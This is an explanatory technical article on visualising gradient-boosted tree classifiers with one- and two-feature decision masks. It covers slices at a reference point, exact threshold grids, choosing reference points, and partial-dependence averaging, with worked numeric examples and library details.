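# Explaining gradient-boosted tree classifiers with one- and two-feature decision masks

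## Gradient-boosted classifiers and the idea of a decision mask

A gradient-boosted tree classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts cases into classes by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. People mostly use such models on tables, in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant or a star, and each column is a feature, meaning one recorded property of the case. *Ensembles*, a chapter of the user guide to the open-source Python library scikit-learn, calls the method "an excellent model" for tabular data. Its drawback is that nobody can understand the finished model by reading it. A person can follow a single tree drawn on paper, but a boosted model has hundreds of trees, and any one of them gives little idea of what their sum does.

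A decision mask is a partial remedy. It plots one or two features and colours each point by the class that the trained classifier assigns there. The plot consists of flat patches with straight edges because of how the trees work.

### Trees as boxes

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each comparing a single feature with a fixed number called the split threshold. An example is "is feature 2 below 2.4?" Cases that pass go to the left branch, and the others go to the right. Each case goes through further tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds one number, the tree's output.

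In feature space, every feature is an axis and every case is a point. Each test cuts that space at right angles to one axis, so each leaf is a box in which the tree's output is constant. The interactive page *visualizing gradient boosting over decision trees* shows this for two features, where the boxes are rectangles and the output looks like flat terraces with cliffs between them.

Training finds the tests greedily. The algorithm starts with all the data in one box, tries the available splits, keeps the one that reduces the error most, and then does the same inside the new boxes. It never revises an earlier split. The result is usually not the best possible tree, but finding the best one is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for all but small datasets.

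### Boosting and the score

A small tree on its own is crude. Boosting starts from a constant and adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the sum so far still makes. Jerome Friedman, a statistician, published the standard account in 2001. The finished model has the form

$$F(x) = C + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

where $C$ is the starting constant, $h_m(x)$ is the output of the $m$-th tree for case $x$, and $M$ is the number of rounds. The learning rate $\eta$ is a factor, often around 0.1, that shrinks every tree's contribution so that no single tree moves the result far. $F(x)$ is the score. This is the notation of Bruun, Hjorth and Agnello (2023), in *Variability selection of Astrophysical sources in PTF (VILLAIN) II*, who used a boosted classifier to label 71 million sources from a sky survey as quasars, stars or galaxies.

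With two classes, the score is the log-odds of the positive class, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F(x)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, which is the usual cutoff. The model predicts the positive class above it and the negative class below it. Users can choose a different cutoff. For example, a bank that treats any default risk over 0.2 as too high uses a score cutoff of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. Because the logistic function always increases, applying the cutoff to the score gives the same predicted class as applying it to the matching probability.

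The "errors" here are the negative gradient of the loss, the number that training minimises and that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For a case with label $y$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the standard loss is the log-loss, $\ln(1+e^{F}) - yF$. Its gradient, the derivative with respect to the score $F$, is $p - y$, where $p$ is the current probability. Training fits each new tree to $y - p$, the gap between the label and that probability, so the trees inside a classifier output continuous numbers rather than classes.

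Some arithmetic shows how slowly this moves. Suppose 20% of the training cases are positive. The starting constant is then the log-odds of 0.2, again −1.39, and every case begins with a probability of 0.2. Suppose the first tree isolates a box with 30 cases, 18 of them positive. As Bruun and colleagues set out, the number in a leaf is

$$w = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda}$$

where $G$ is the sum of the gradients in the box, $H$ is the sum of the second derivatives (each equal to $p(1-p)$), and $\lambda$ is an optional penalty against large values. Here $G = 30 \times 0.2 - 18 = -12$ and $H = 30 \times 0.16 = 4.8$, so with no penalty the leaf holds 2.5. A learning rate of 0.1 cuts that to 0.25. The score in the box rises from −1.39 to −1.14 and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.24, even though 60% of the cases there are positive. The second tree works on the gap that remains, and so on for the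 other rounds.

With more than two classes, the usual procedure builds one tree per class in every round. Each class $k$ then has a score $F_k(x)$ of its own, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{F_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(x)}}$$

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The predicted class changes wherever two scores tie for the highest, not at a single cutoff.

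Bruun and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds for their three classes, which means up to 600 trees. The version trained on all features and all labelled data had a limit of 58 leaves per tree, so it could have almost 35,000 overlapping boxes in a 42-dimensional space.

### Histogram-based training

The slow part of boosting is the search for splits. A classical implementation sorts the cases by every feature at every node, then considers a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values. Histogram-based training avoids most of this work by grouping each feature's values into a limited number of bins once, before the first tree. Scikit-learn's *HistGradientBoostingClassifier* implements this method with at most 255 bins per feature, plus one for missing values.

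At each node the algorithm adds up the gradients and second derivatives of the cases in every bin. Those sums are all it needs to compare splits, because the gain from a split depends only on the totals to its left and right:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda} - \frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}\right)$$

One pass along the histogram gives the gain at every bin edge. For $n$ cases, the computation per feature at a node falls from order $n \log n$ to order $n$.

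The price is that numerical splits can fall only on bin edges. All the trees share the same edges, so a feature with 255 bins has at most 254 possible split thresholds in the entire ensemble, however many trees there are. Along one feature the score is therefore a staircase with at most 255 steps, and over two features it is a patchwork of at most 65,025 rectangles. (Categorical features work differently: a split divides the categories into two groups, and there is no threshold.)

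The bin edges depend on both the data and the software version. According to the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), if a feature has fewer distinct values than the maximum number of bins and the user supplies no case weights, the edges are the midpoints between neighbouring values. Otherwise the edges are quantiles, which put roughly equal amounts of data in each bin, so bins are narrower where cases are denser. The notes list this as a correction to earlier behaviour, so refitting an old model under 1.9 may slightly shift its split thresholds and the edges in a mask.

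Missing values don't have to be filled in before training. At each split, the training algorithm tries sending the cases with missing values to the left and to the right, and stores the direction that gives the larger gain. In a toy example from scikit-learn with one feature, the values 0 and 1 belong to class 0, while the value 2 and a missing value belong to class 1. The fitted model puts the missing case in class 1. If a feature had no missing values during training, a case that lacks it at prediction time goes to whichever side of the split received more training cases. Missing values affect masks slightly, because they have no position on an axis and can appear only in a separate strip beside the plot.

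### Libraries and defaults

LightGBM, XGBoost and scikit-learn account for much of the practical use. LightGBM inspired scikit-learn's histogram version, and XGBoost now also uses the histogram method by default. The latest scikit-learn release is 1.9.1, dated 10 September 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page *scikit-learn*. The notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026) are dated November 2026 but still labelled as in development. LightGBM's R package, *Light Gradient Boosting Machine* (Shi, Ke and colleagues, 2026), was at version 4.7.0 in July. XGBoost's documentation covers changes up to at least version 3.3.0.

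The defaults are similar, but XGBoost's learning rate is higher. The LightGBM column follows the version 4.4.0 documentation, except for the number of bins, which comes from an older build of the manual.

| Default setting | scikit-learn | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limit on tree size | 31 leaves | 31 leaves | depth 6, so at most 64 leaves |
| Bins per feature | 255, plus one for missing values | 255 | 256 |
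| Trees per round with K classes | K | K | K |

scikit-learn and LightGBM both run 100 rounds by default, though scikit-learn may stop sooner on training sets of more than 10,000 cases, where it sets aside a tenth of the data and ends training once the loss there no longer improves. XGBoost also offers trees that serve all classes at once, an option that its documentation marks as unfinished. For anyone drawing masks, the most useful setting to know is how to get the raw score. The method `decision_function` returns it in scikit-learn, and the objective `binary:logitraw` does so in XGBoost.

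### How random forests differ

A random forest is also an ensemble of trees, and its masks also consist of boxes, but it doesn't add up successive corrections. Each tree trains independently on its own random resample of the data and predicts the class directly. In Leo Breiman's original 2001 version the trees voted, while scikit-learn averages their probabilities. Any single tree from a forest could therefore be used as a classifier, though a poor one. This isn't true of a boosted model, where the fiftieth tree is useless without the previous forty-nine because it was trained only to correct their remaining errors.

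For a forest, the averaged probability replaces the score, with a cutoff of 0.5 when there are two classes. Forests typically use deep trees and boosting shallow ones. Scikit-learn's forests also do not bin the features, so their split thresholds can fall between any two neighbouring training values, and a forest's mask can have much finer steps. The choice between forests and boosting depends mostly on accuracy and speed. *Features in Histogram Gradient Boosting Trees*, from scikit-learn, describes histogram boosting as often performing better, especially above about ten thousand cases.

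### From boxes to a coloured plane

An invented model with two features and two trees is small enough to draw in full. A lender predicts repayment from an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. The constant is −0.4. The first tree adds 0.6 if income is at least 30 and subtracts 0.8 otherwise. The second adds 0.5 if debt is below 10; for larger debts it adds 0.1 when income is at least 50 and subtracts 0.7 when it is lower. (The learning rate is already in these numbers.) Together the two trees cut the plane into five boxes:

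| Income | Debt | Score | Probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 30 | below 10 | −0.7 | 0.33 | refuse |
| below 30 | 10 or more | −1.9 | 0.13 | refuse |
| 30 or more | below 10 | 0.7 | 0.67 | grant |
| 30 to below 50 | 10 or more | −0.5 | 0.38 | refuse |
| 50 or more | 10 or more | 0.3 | 0.57 | grant |

The decision mask plots income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical one, and gives each box one of two colours according to the last column. The edge between the colours is the decision boundary. It rises along an income of 30 until debt reaches 10, runs right to an income of 50, and then rises again. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 can see that either a little less debt or much more income would have changed the outcome. The mask doesn't show how close each decision was, so the boxes at 0.57 and 0.67 have the same colour.

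"Decision mask" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Terms used in the literature include slices or sections, decision-region plots and conditional decision functions, as well as partial dependence plots when the picture shows an average. scikit-learn's plotting tool, `DecisionBoundaryDisplay`, can colour a plane by predicted class, probability or raw score, but only colouring by predicted class gives a decision mask in the strict sense. Version 1.10 renames the parameter for choosing colours from `multiclass_colors` to `target_colors`.

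The lender's mask is complete because the model has only two features. Bruun and colleagues' classifier has 42, which makes 861 pairs of axes, and each pair leaves 40 features that need values before the model can produce a score. A slice mask takes those values from one reference point, a real or artificial case, and shows how the decision changes when only the plotted features change. An averaged mask puts the plotted values into every row of a dataset (the background data), averages the model's outputs to get the partial dependence, and colours each point by which side of the cutoff that average falls on.

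## Masks made by fixing the other features

Drawing a slice mask takes a trained model, its prediction function and one complete case to start from. The procedure is the same for any classifier:

1. Choose a reference point, with a value for every feature that the model uses.
2. Choose one or two features to plot.
3. Lay a grid over their ranges. With 200 values for each of two features, the grid has 40,000 points.
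4. Build a table with one row per grid point. Put the grid values in the plotted columns and copy the reference point's values into all the other columns.
5. Run the model on the table.
6. Colour each grid point by the class that the model predicts for its row.

For Bruun and colleagues' 42-feature classifier, the 40,000 rows would agree in 40 columns and differ only in the two plotted ones. In symbols, let $S$ be the set of plotted features, $C$ the set of all the others, and $r_C$ the reference point's values for the features in $C$. The colour at a grid point $x_S$ depends on

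$$F(x_S,\; x_C = r_C)$$

and on which side of the cutoff that score falls. This is close to the notation of Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, who call the fixed values the "section point".

The colour at a grid point is the model's decision for a case with exactly those values, without any averaging or simplification of the model. O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2016), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, name this as an advantage of slicing at a single point over methods that condition on a region of values. The only approximation comes from the grid, because the model never runs on the values between grid points.

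### The exact grid

Even that approximation can be avoided with a tree ensemble. The split thresholds for one feature, collected from all the trees and sorted, divide its range into intervals. Within an interval, no test changes its outcome, so the case stays in the same leaf of every tree and the score is constant. One evaluation per interval therefore gives the complete slice along that feature. For two features, the thresholds form a grid of rectangles, and the complete slice takes one evaluation per rectangle.

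The particle-physics paper *On the reduction of negative-weight events in MC@NLO with Machine Learning techniques* (2026) calls the regions in which no tree changes its leaf the "common refinement" of the trees' partitions, and notes that they can be smaller than the leaves of any single tree. A grid drawn through all the thresholds can be finer still. The lender's two trees make five boxes, but their thresholds (30 and 50 for income, 10 for debt) make a grid of six cells. The grid has an extra cell because the income threshold of 50 matters only for larger debts. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that any partition into boxes can be completed into a grid this way. The extra cells require a few more evaluations, but nobody has to work out the shapes of the regions.

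Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, count the cells of the entire feature space. If $|H_j|$ is the number of distinct split thresholds on feature $j$, and there are $p$ features, the number of cells is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{p}\left(|H_j|+1\right)$$

With 42 features and 254 thresholds on each, that comes to about $10^{101}$, so a complete table of the model's decisions is infeasible. Vidal and colleagues instead look for the smallest single tree that makes the same decisions as the ensemble everywhere, and they prove that finding it is NP-hard. A slice over two features is feasible because it leaves out the rest of the space. It needs only $(|H_j|+1)(|H_k|+1)$ evaluations, one per rectangle, which is at most 65,025 for a histogram-based model. If the mask also has strips for missing values, each axis gains one position and the maximum becomes 65,536.

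One can draw the exact mask by evaluating the model at the midpoint of every interval, plus one value below the lowest threshold and one above the highest, and then coloring whole rectangles. The outermost cells extend to infinity, so whoever draws the mask chooses where the picture stops. Using midpoints also avoids values that lie exactly on a threshold, which libraries may handle differently. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), such a value goes to the left branch, and scikit-learn's binning code, in a copy published by NetApp (2021), puts it in the lower bin.

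Most masks need far fewer than 65,025 evaluations. A hundred trees with 31 leaves each contain 3,000 splits. Across 42 features, this gives an average of at most about 71 thresholds per feature, so a typical pair would need around 5,000 evaluations. Important features have more splits, so their masks are finer. Fixing the other features also makes some thresholds irrelevant. In the lender's model with debt fixed at 8, no case reaches the test on an income of 50, so the slice along income has a single step, at 30.

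A regular 200 by 200 grid needs 40,000 evaluations and can still miss cells. Suppose incomes in the training data run from 0 to 1,000,000 dollars, but half of the applicants earn between 30,000 and 50,000. Quantile bins follow the data, so about 127 of the 255 bins lie in that range, each around 157 dollars wide. The grid points are about 5,000 dollars apart, so only four fall in that range, and the mask can show at most four of its 127 columns. Most of the evaluations are at high incomes, where many neighbouring grid points share a cell. An edge in the mask can also be off by up to the grid spacing.

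Split thresholds lie between training values, so a region with few training cases has few thresholds and large cells. *Gradient boosting machine with partially randomized decision trees* (2020) notes that the model's output may make large jumps in such regions.

Random forests are harder to draw exactly. Without bins, a feature with 5,000 distinct training values can have up to 4,999 thresholds, and two such features can make up to 25 million cells. A reasonable compromise is to use a regular grid over the whole range, then an exact one over a small window of interest.

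### Three trees and four slices

A small invented model shows how much a slice depends on its reference point. It has three features and three trees, with no starting constant and with the learning rate already included:

- $T_1$ is −1 if $x_1$ is at most 4, and +1 otherwise.
- $T_2$ depends on $x_1$ and $x_3$. When $x_3$ is at most 5, it is +1 if $x_1$ is at most 6, and −1 otherwise. When $x_3$ is above 5, the two signs swap.
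- $T_3$ is −0.5 if $x_2$ is at most 3, and +0.5 otherwise.

The score is $T_1 + T_2 + T_3$, and the model predicts the positive class when the score is above 0. The thresholds are 4 and 6 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and 5 for $x_3$, so the whole space has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells.

A slice along $x_1$ from a reference point with $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 3$, both low, has $T_3 = -0.5$ throughout. Up to $x_1 = 4$, $T_1$ is −1 and $T_2$ is +1, so the score is −0.5. Between 4 and 6, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are both +1, so the score is 1.5. Above 6, $T_2$ drops to −1 and the score returns to −0.5. The slice is therefore positive only between 4 and 6.

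The other reference points give three more slices. "High" in the table means above the feature's threshold, and "low" means at or below it.

| Reference point | Score, $x_1$ up to 4 | Score, 4 to 6 | Score, above 6 | Where the slice is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ high, $x_3$ low | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | everywhere |
| $x_2$ high, $x_3$ high | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | above 4 |
| $x_2$ low, $x_3$ low | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | between 4 and 6 |
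| $x_2$ low, $x_3$ high | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | above 6 |

Someone who saw only the first slice would conclude that $x_1$ doesn't matter. The second slice suggests a minimum value of 4 and the fourth a minimum of 6, while in the third the prediction becomes negative when $x_1$ is too high. All four slices show the same model correctly. When $x_2$ is low, raising $x_1$ from 5 to 7 changes the prediction from positive to negative if $x_3$ is also low, and from negative to positive if $x_3$ is high. A statement such as "the model accepts cases with $x_1$ above 4" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the values of the other features.

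Plotting a second feature helps, but the mask still depends on the values at which the other features are fixed. A mask over $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_3$ low contains the first and third slices as its upper and lower halves. The same mask with $x_3$ high contains the other two. Together the two masks show all 12 cells, so they describe this model completely. With 42 features, no such small set of masks describes the model completely, and what a mask shows depends largely on the choice of reference point.

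Real models behave this way too. Hurley and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the number of bicycles rented on a given day from the weather and the calendar. They then plotted slices of this forest over temperature and humidity from different reference points, all with good weather and a non-holiday weekend. Humidity had a negligible effect on the predicted number in spring 2011, but high humidity reduced it in autumn 2012.

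### Choosing the reference point

If the aim is to explain one decision, the reference point is the case that the decision was about. The choice is less clear when the aim is to describe the model in general, because someone has to pick one case to represent the others.

A common choice is to fix each of the other features at its median. The R package plotmo does this by default, using the most common category for categorical features (Milborrow (2026), *Plotting regression surfaces with plotmo*). Medians are quick to compute and are little affected by extreme values, but together they may describe a case that doesn't exist. Suppose that in the data for the three-tree model half the cases have $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 10$, and the other half have $x_2 = 8$ and $x_3 = 2$. The medians are 5 and 6, both high, so the median slice turns positive at 4. This matches none of the real cases, since the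 decision turns positive at 6 for half of them and is positive everywhere for the other half.

A median can be unrepresentative even when many cases are close to it. Milborrow generates 5,000 artificial cases with two features spread evenly between 0 and 1. As $x_1$ increases, the outcome rises when $x_2$ is above 0.7, falls when $x_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.7, and rises and then falls when $x_2$ is below 0.4. The median of $x_2$ is about 0.5, so plotmo's slice through a random forest trained on these data shows a falling line, which is wrong for the 70% of cases where $x_2$ is outside the middle range.

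The medoid is the row of the dataset with the smallest total distance to all the other rows. It is a better default than the median because it is always a real case, not an invented combination of feature values. Hurley and colleagues use it as the starting point in condvis2, their R package for interactive slicing. Finding it requires the distances between all pairs of rows, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows, so the package uses at most 4,000 rows by default. The medoid is still only one case, so it shows only one of the three-tree model's four different slices along $x_1$.

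The usual remedy is to use several reference points and compare the masks. The simplest way is to pick rows at random. Another is to cluster the data and use each cluster's medoid, its most central row. Hurley and colleagues compared these methods on two real datasets of 2,000 rows and 15 numerical features, covering decathlon results and house sales in Ames, Iowa. For each of 30 reference points, they counted the rows within one standard deviation of the slice on every fixed feature. Random reference points averaged 8.2 such rows in the decathlon data and 16.0 in the Ames data. Medoids raised the averages to 22.4 and 25.4, so clustering is worthwhile on real data, though these are still only about 1% of the rows. In simulated data with independent features, both methods found between one and two such rows, so most slices had almost no rows nearby except the reference point itself.

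Users can also choose reference points for what they may reveal. Condvis2 can step through the cases that a classifier gets wrong, or those on which two models disagree. Hurley and colleagues applied this to two classifiers trained on data from 399 people to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. A random forest made no errors on the training data and two on 100 test cases, while a single decision tree made 20 errors on the training data and six on the test cases. In slices over the two most important measurements, with a healthy person as the reference point, the two models coloured the areas near real cases in the same way. Most of the tree's errors had similar values on those two measurements, in an area where the forest's probabilities also fluctuated. Moving the reference point through the errors revealed this pattern, which a mask from one typical patient would not have shown.

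The number of features limits this kind of search. Hurley and colleagues consider their tours useful for up to about 30 features. For larger models, they suggest exploring the most important features and leaving the rest at their initial values. But a reference point taken from a real row then matches that row only on the explored features, so it is no longer a real case.

### Models retrained on two features

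Many decision-boundary plots in tutorials look like slice masks but show a different model. The plane is coloured by the predictions of a new classifier trained on only two columns of a dataset. No reference point is needed because this classifier has no other features to fix.

Scikit-learn's plotting tool encourages training a model on only two features. Its method for drawing a boundary directly from a model, described in scikit-learn's *DecisionBoundaryDisplay*, accepts only data with two columns. A gallery example, scikit-learn's *Plot classification probability*, trains a `HistGradientBoostingClassifier` to tell three species of iris apart using the first two of four measurements. The other two are left out "for visualization", according to a comment in the code. The model classifies 83% of the held-out flowers correctly. The example demonstrates how boosting divides a plane, but it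 doesn't show how a classifier trained on all four measurements would do so.

A slice and a retrained model show different probabilities. A slice shows the full model's estimate of the chance of the positive class given all the features, with the unplotted ones held fixed. A model retrained on the two plotted features estimates the chance given those two alone, averaging over the values the other features tend to take alongside them. Suppose that repayment of a loan depends only on income, and that people with higher incomes live where houses cost more. If the full model has learned this correctly, a slice along local house prices with income fixed has a single colour. A model trained on house prices alone would show a decision boundary, because house prices are correlated with income. An analyst who mistook that plot for a slice would wrongly report that the lender's model penalises applicants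 from cheaper areas.

A reply in *Decision Boundary Display blocked*, a thread on the forum of an online scikit-learn course, gives the same warning about training on a subset of the features. Participants in the thread also found a bug that let `HistGradientBoostingClassifier` pass the two-column check. The tool then appeared to plot the first two features with arbitrary values in the other columns, producing a slice of the full model at a reference point nobody had chosen.

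The same tool can easily draw a proper slice. A user can follow the six steps above and pass the resulting arrays of grid coordinates and predictions directly to the `DecisionBoundaryDisplay` class. The automatic method uses a grid of only 100 by 100 points by default. The default drawing style, `contourf`, interpolates between grid points, which can show slanted edges that a tree ensemble doesn't have. The `pcolormesh` style avoids this by drawing rectangles.

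PRTools, a pattern-recognition toolbox for Matlab, reports an error if a user tries to draw a classifier with more than two features over a scatterplot. 37steps' *FAQ Scatterplots* explains that this had confused many students. The dots in a scatterplot are projections, so each keeps its own values for the features that the plot leaves out, whereas a slice fixes those features at one set of values. If a training case plotted over a slice mask differs in colour from the background, the model may still classify it correctly using the case's own values.

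### Tools and their history

Slicing began as a way to look at mathematical functions and simulations. In *HyperSlice*, van Wijk and van Liere (1993) proposed showing a function of many variables as a matrix of two-dimensional slices through the same point, with one panel for each pair of variables. Panels on the diagonal show how the function changes with one variable alone. The user moves the point by dragging a panel with the mouse, and the other panels update. The layout treats all variables alike, and the user doesn't have to choose which pair to plot, but the number of panels is the square of the number of variables. Four variables need 16 panels, and 42 would need 1,764.

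A follow-up report from 1994, van Liere and van Wijk's *Visualization of Multi-Dimensional Scalar Functions Using HyperSlice*, added contour lines at a value set by the user. In one example, the function gives an orbit's eccentricity from four quantities, including the starting position and velocity. A contour at an eccentricity of 1 divides each panel into starting conditions that lead to a closed, elliptical orbit and those that lead to an open, hyperbolic one. The panels would be slice masks if the function were a classifier's score and the contour were drawn at the cutoff.

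In HyperSlice, the user chooses the point. *Sliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller, 2017) instead samples many points and draws all their one-dimensional slices together, with one plot for each variable. *Hypersliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Möller and colleagues, 2018) extends this to two-dimensional slices in the HyperSlice layout.

Statisticians developed similar tools for fitted models. O'Connell and colleagues' condvis, the predecessor of condvis2, lets the user choose a reference point by clicking on plots of the other features, and displays the observed cases near the slice. One of their examples is a random forest that uses six chemical measurements to identify which of three grape varieties a wine comes from. Its slice over alcohol and phenols is a slice mask with three colours. O'Connell and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 fixed features, and advise against the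 method for categorical features with more than four or five categories.

Plotmo is the quickest way to get slices in R. It began as part of the package earth, according to RDocumentation's *plotmo*, the help page for version 1.0. Milborrow's *plotmo* (2026) lists version 3.7.0, from January, as the latest release. For boosted models made with the R package gbm, plotmo plots up to ten of the most important features singly and all six pairs of the top four. It can colour a plane by predicted class, and two settings, `grid.func` and `grid.levels`, replace the medians with other values. But it has trouble with XGBoost, whose R models don't store the training data in a form plotmo can recover. Milborrow acknowledges the method's limits and warns that "over-interpretation is a temptation".

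In Python, mlxtend's `plot_decision_regions` function makes slice masks of any classifier with a `predict` method. If the model has more than two features, the user sets the values of the others with `filler_feature_values`. A second argument, `filler_feature_ranges`, limits the plotted training cases to those near the chosen values. One of the library's examples fixes a third feature at −4, −1, 1 and 4 and shows the four masks side by side, which is good practice for any model with more than two features.

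| Tool | Language | Where the other features' values come from |
|---|---|---|
| condvis2 | R | the medoid at first, then clicks or tours |
| plotmo | R | medians and most common categories, unless changed |
| mlxtend | Python | the user |
| `DecisionBoundaryDisplay` | Python | nowhere: automatic plotting takes two-feature models only |

All of these tools treat the model as a black box and evaluate it on a regular grid, without using the split thresholds. They can therefore work with any classifier, but they don't find the exact edges that a tree ensemble could provide.

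At the extreme, every row of the dataset serves as a reference point, and a slice is drawn from each. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, do this for one feature at a time. With thousands of rows, the curves overlap, as O'Connell and colleagues note, and the plot becomes hard to read. Averaging the curves gives a single line, the partial dependence.

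## Masks made by averaging over the data

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that set out gradient boosting, also proposed partial dependence as a way to plot the finished model against one or two of its features. For feature $j$ and $N$ rows of background data, it is

$$\bar F_j(x_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\left(x_j,\; x_{-j}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ stands for row $i$'s values on all features except $j$. With two plotted features, each row keeps its values on all features except those two:

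$$\bar F_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\left(x_j,\; x_k,\; x_{-jk}^{(i)}\right)$$

A cutoff turns this average into a mask. Suppose the background data for the lender's model are four applicants with debts of 5, 8, 12 and 20. At an income of 40, the first two have a score of 0.7 and the other two −0.5. The partial dependence is 0.1, just above the cutoff of 0, so the mask's colour there is "grant". The partial dependence is 0.5 at an income of 60 and −1.3 below 30. The averaged mask along income therefore has a single edge, at 30, and doesn't show the change at 50, which decides the outcome for the two applicants with larger debts.

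Every term in the sum is constant between split thresholds, so the average is too. The exact grid therefore works as it does for slices, except that each cell needs $N$ evaluations instead of one.

Friedman also considered averaging only over cases that have the plotted value, but noted that the result would pick up associations between the features. In the earlier example where repayment depends only on income, the partial dependence on local house prices is flat, because changing a row's house price does not change its income. An average over the people who live in areas with each price level would rise with the price. The drawback of partial dependence is that some of the altered rows describe cases that could not exist.

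Partial dependence completely describes a feature's effect when that effect adds to the effects of the other features. If the score is $g(x_j)$ plus some function of the other features, every row's curve has the shape of $g$, and so does the average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, point out that this holds no matter how strongly the features are correlated.

A mask depends not only on the shape but also on where the score crosses the cutoff, and individual rows can cross it in a different place from the average even without any interaction. Suppose a feature adds −1, 0 and 1 to the score in three successive intervals, and everything else adds −0.5 for half of the rows and 0.7 for the other half. The partial dependence is then −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, so the mask turns positive at the first threshold. The decision changes there for the rows with 0.7, but at the second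 threshold for the rows with −0.5.

### Score, probability or vote

A mask can be made by averaging the classifier's score, its probability, or its predicted class (1 for positive, 0 for negative). Averaging the predicted class gives the share of rows that the model classes as positive. The three outputs always lead to the same decision for a single case, but their averages may lead to different decisions.

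Suppose four background rows have scores of 5, −1, −1 and −1 at some point of the mask. The mean score is 0.5, which gives a positive result. The probabilities are 0.99 for the first row and 0.27 for each of the others, so their mean is 0.45, which is below 0.5 and gives a negative result. A majority vote is also negative, because only one row in four is positive. In the second row of the table, the vote differs from the other two results.

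| Scores of the four rows | Mean score | Mean probability | Share classed positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −1, −1, −1 | 0.5 (positive) | 0.45 (negative) | 25% (negative) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −5 | −1.18 (negative) | 0.40 (negative) | 75% (positive) |

The disagreement arises because the logistic function flattens out at both ends. Raising the first row's score from 5 to 9 would raise the mean score of the four rows by 1 and the mean probability by less than 0.002, and it would not change the vote. A few rows with extreme scores can therefore determine the colour of a mask based on mean scores.

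Which average to use depends on the question. The mean score is best for studying the shape of an effect, because the trees' outputs add up on that scale. The vote counts the background cases that would get a positive decision. The mean probability estimates how many of those background cases would turn out to be positive, and is only as accurate as the model's probabilities.

With more than two classes, Friedman plots the partial dependence of each class's score $F_k$ separately. The obvious mask shows the class with the highest average score, but the model may not predict that class for any row. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and two background rows. The first row has scores of 3, 2 and −5, so the model predicts A. The second has −5, 2 and 3, so it predicts C. The mean scores are −1, 2 and −1, so the mask shows B, which the model predicts for neither row. Averaging probabilities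 instead puts B last in this example, but a class that is a close second in every row can still have the highest average. This can't happen with two classes, because scores that are all negative have a negative mean.

### What scikit-learn averages

In scikit-learn, whether a partial dependence plot averages scores or probabilities depends on settings that seem unrelated to that choice. According to its documentation, `PartialDependenceDisplay` averages scores by default for a `HistGradientBoostingClassifier`, because it uses a fast method for tree ensembles that works only with scores. If the user weights the rows, or also asks for the curves of individual rows with `kind='both'`, the tool switches to a slower general method, which averages probabilities by default. The fast method doesn't support random forest classifiers, so their default plots show probabilities too. Default plots of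 a forest and a boosted model therefore have different vertical scales, even for the same data.

The scale matters when someone draws a cutoff on the plot. A cutoff of 0.5 on the score scale corresponds to a probability of 0.62, and a cutoff of 0 on the probability scale makes the entire mask positive. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 must be scores. An example in scikit-learn's user guide page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* prints a partial dependence of 2.466 for a boosted classifier.

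To average probabilities for a boosted model, the user has to set `method='brute'`, which is slower. Setting only `response_method='predict_proba'` raises an error in the version 1.2.1 code by Prettenhofer and Stephens (*_partial_dependence.py*). The display has no option for averaging a classifier's predicted classes, so anyone who wants that average must compute it separately.

For scikit-learn's older class, `GradientBoostingClassifier`, the fast method leaves out the starting constant. If 20% of the training cases are positive, the constant is −1.39, so the plotted values are 1.39 too high and the correct cutoff on the plot is 1.39 instead of 0. The histogram version doesn't have this problem.

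The default grid has 100 equally spaced values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each feature, so the plot omits the extremes. Since version 1.7, users can pass any list of values through the `custom_values` parameter, including the midpoints between split thresholds, which capture every step of the step function.

### Effects that cancel

The three-tree model shows what averaging can lose. Suppose the four combinations of high and low $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equally common in the background data. Averaging the four slices along $x_1$ gives:

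| Average over the four groups | $x_1$ up to 4 | 4 to 6 | above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean probability | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Share classed positive | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The edge at 4 appears on all three measures, but the change at 6 appears on none of them. Crossing 6 still changes the score by 2 in every group. The score falls in the two groups with low $x_3$ and rises in the two with high $x_3$, and when $x_2$ is low this reverses the decision. The change is missing from the measures because the second tree, which produces it, averages to zero at every value of $x_1$.

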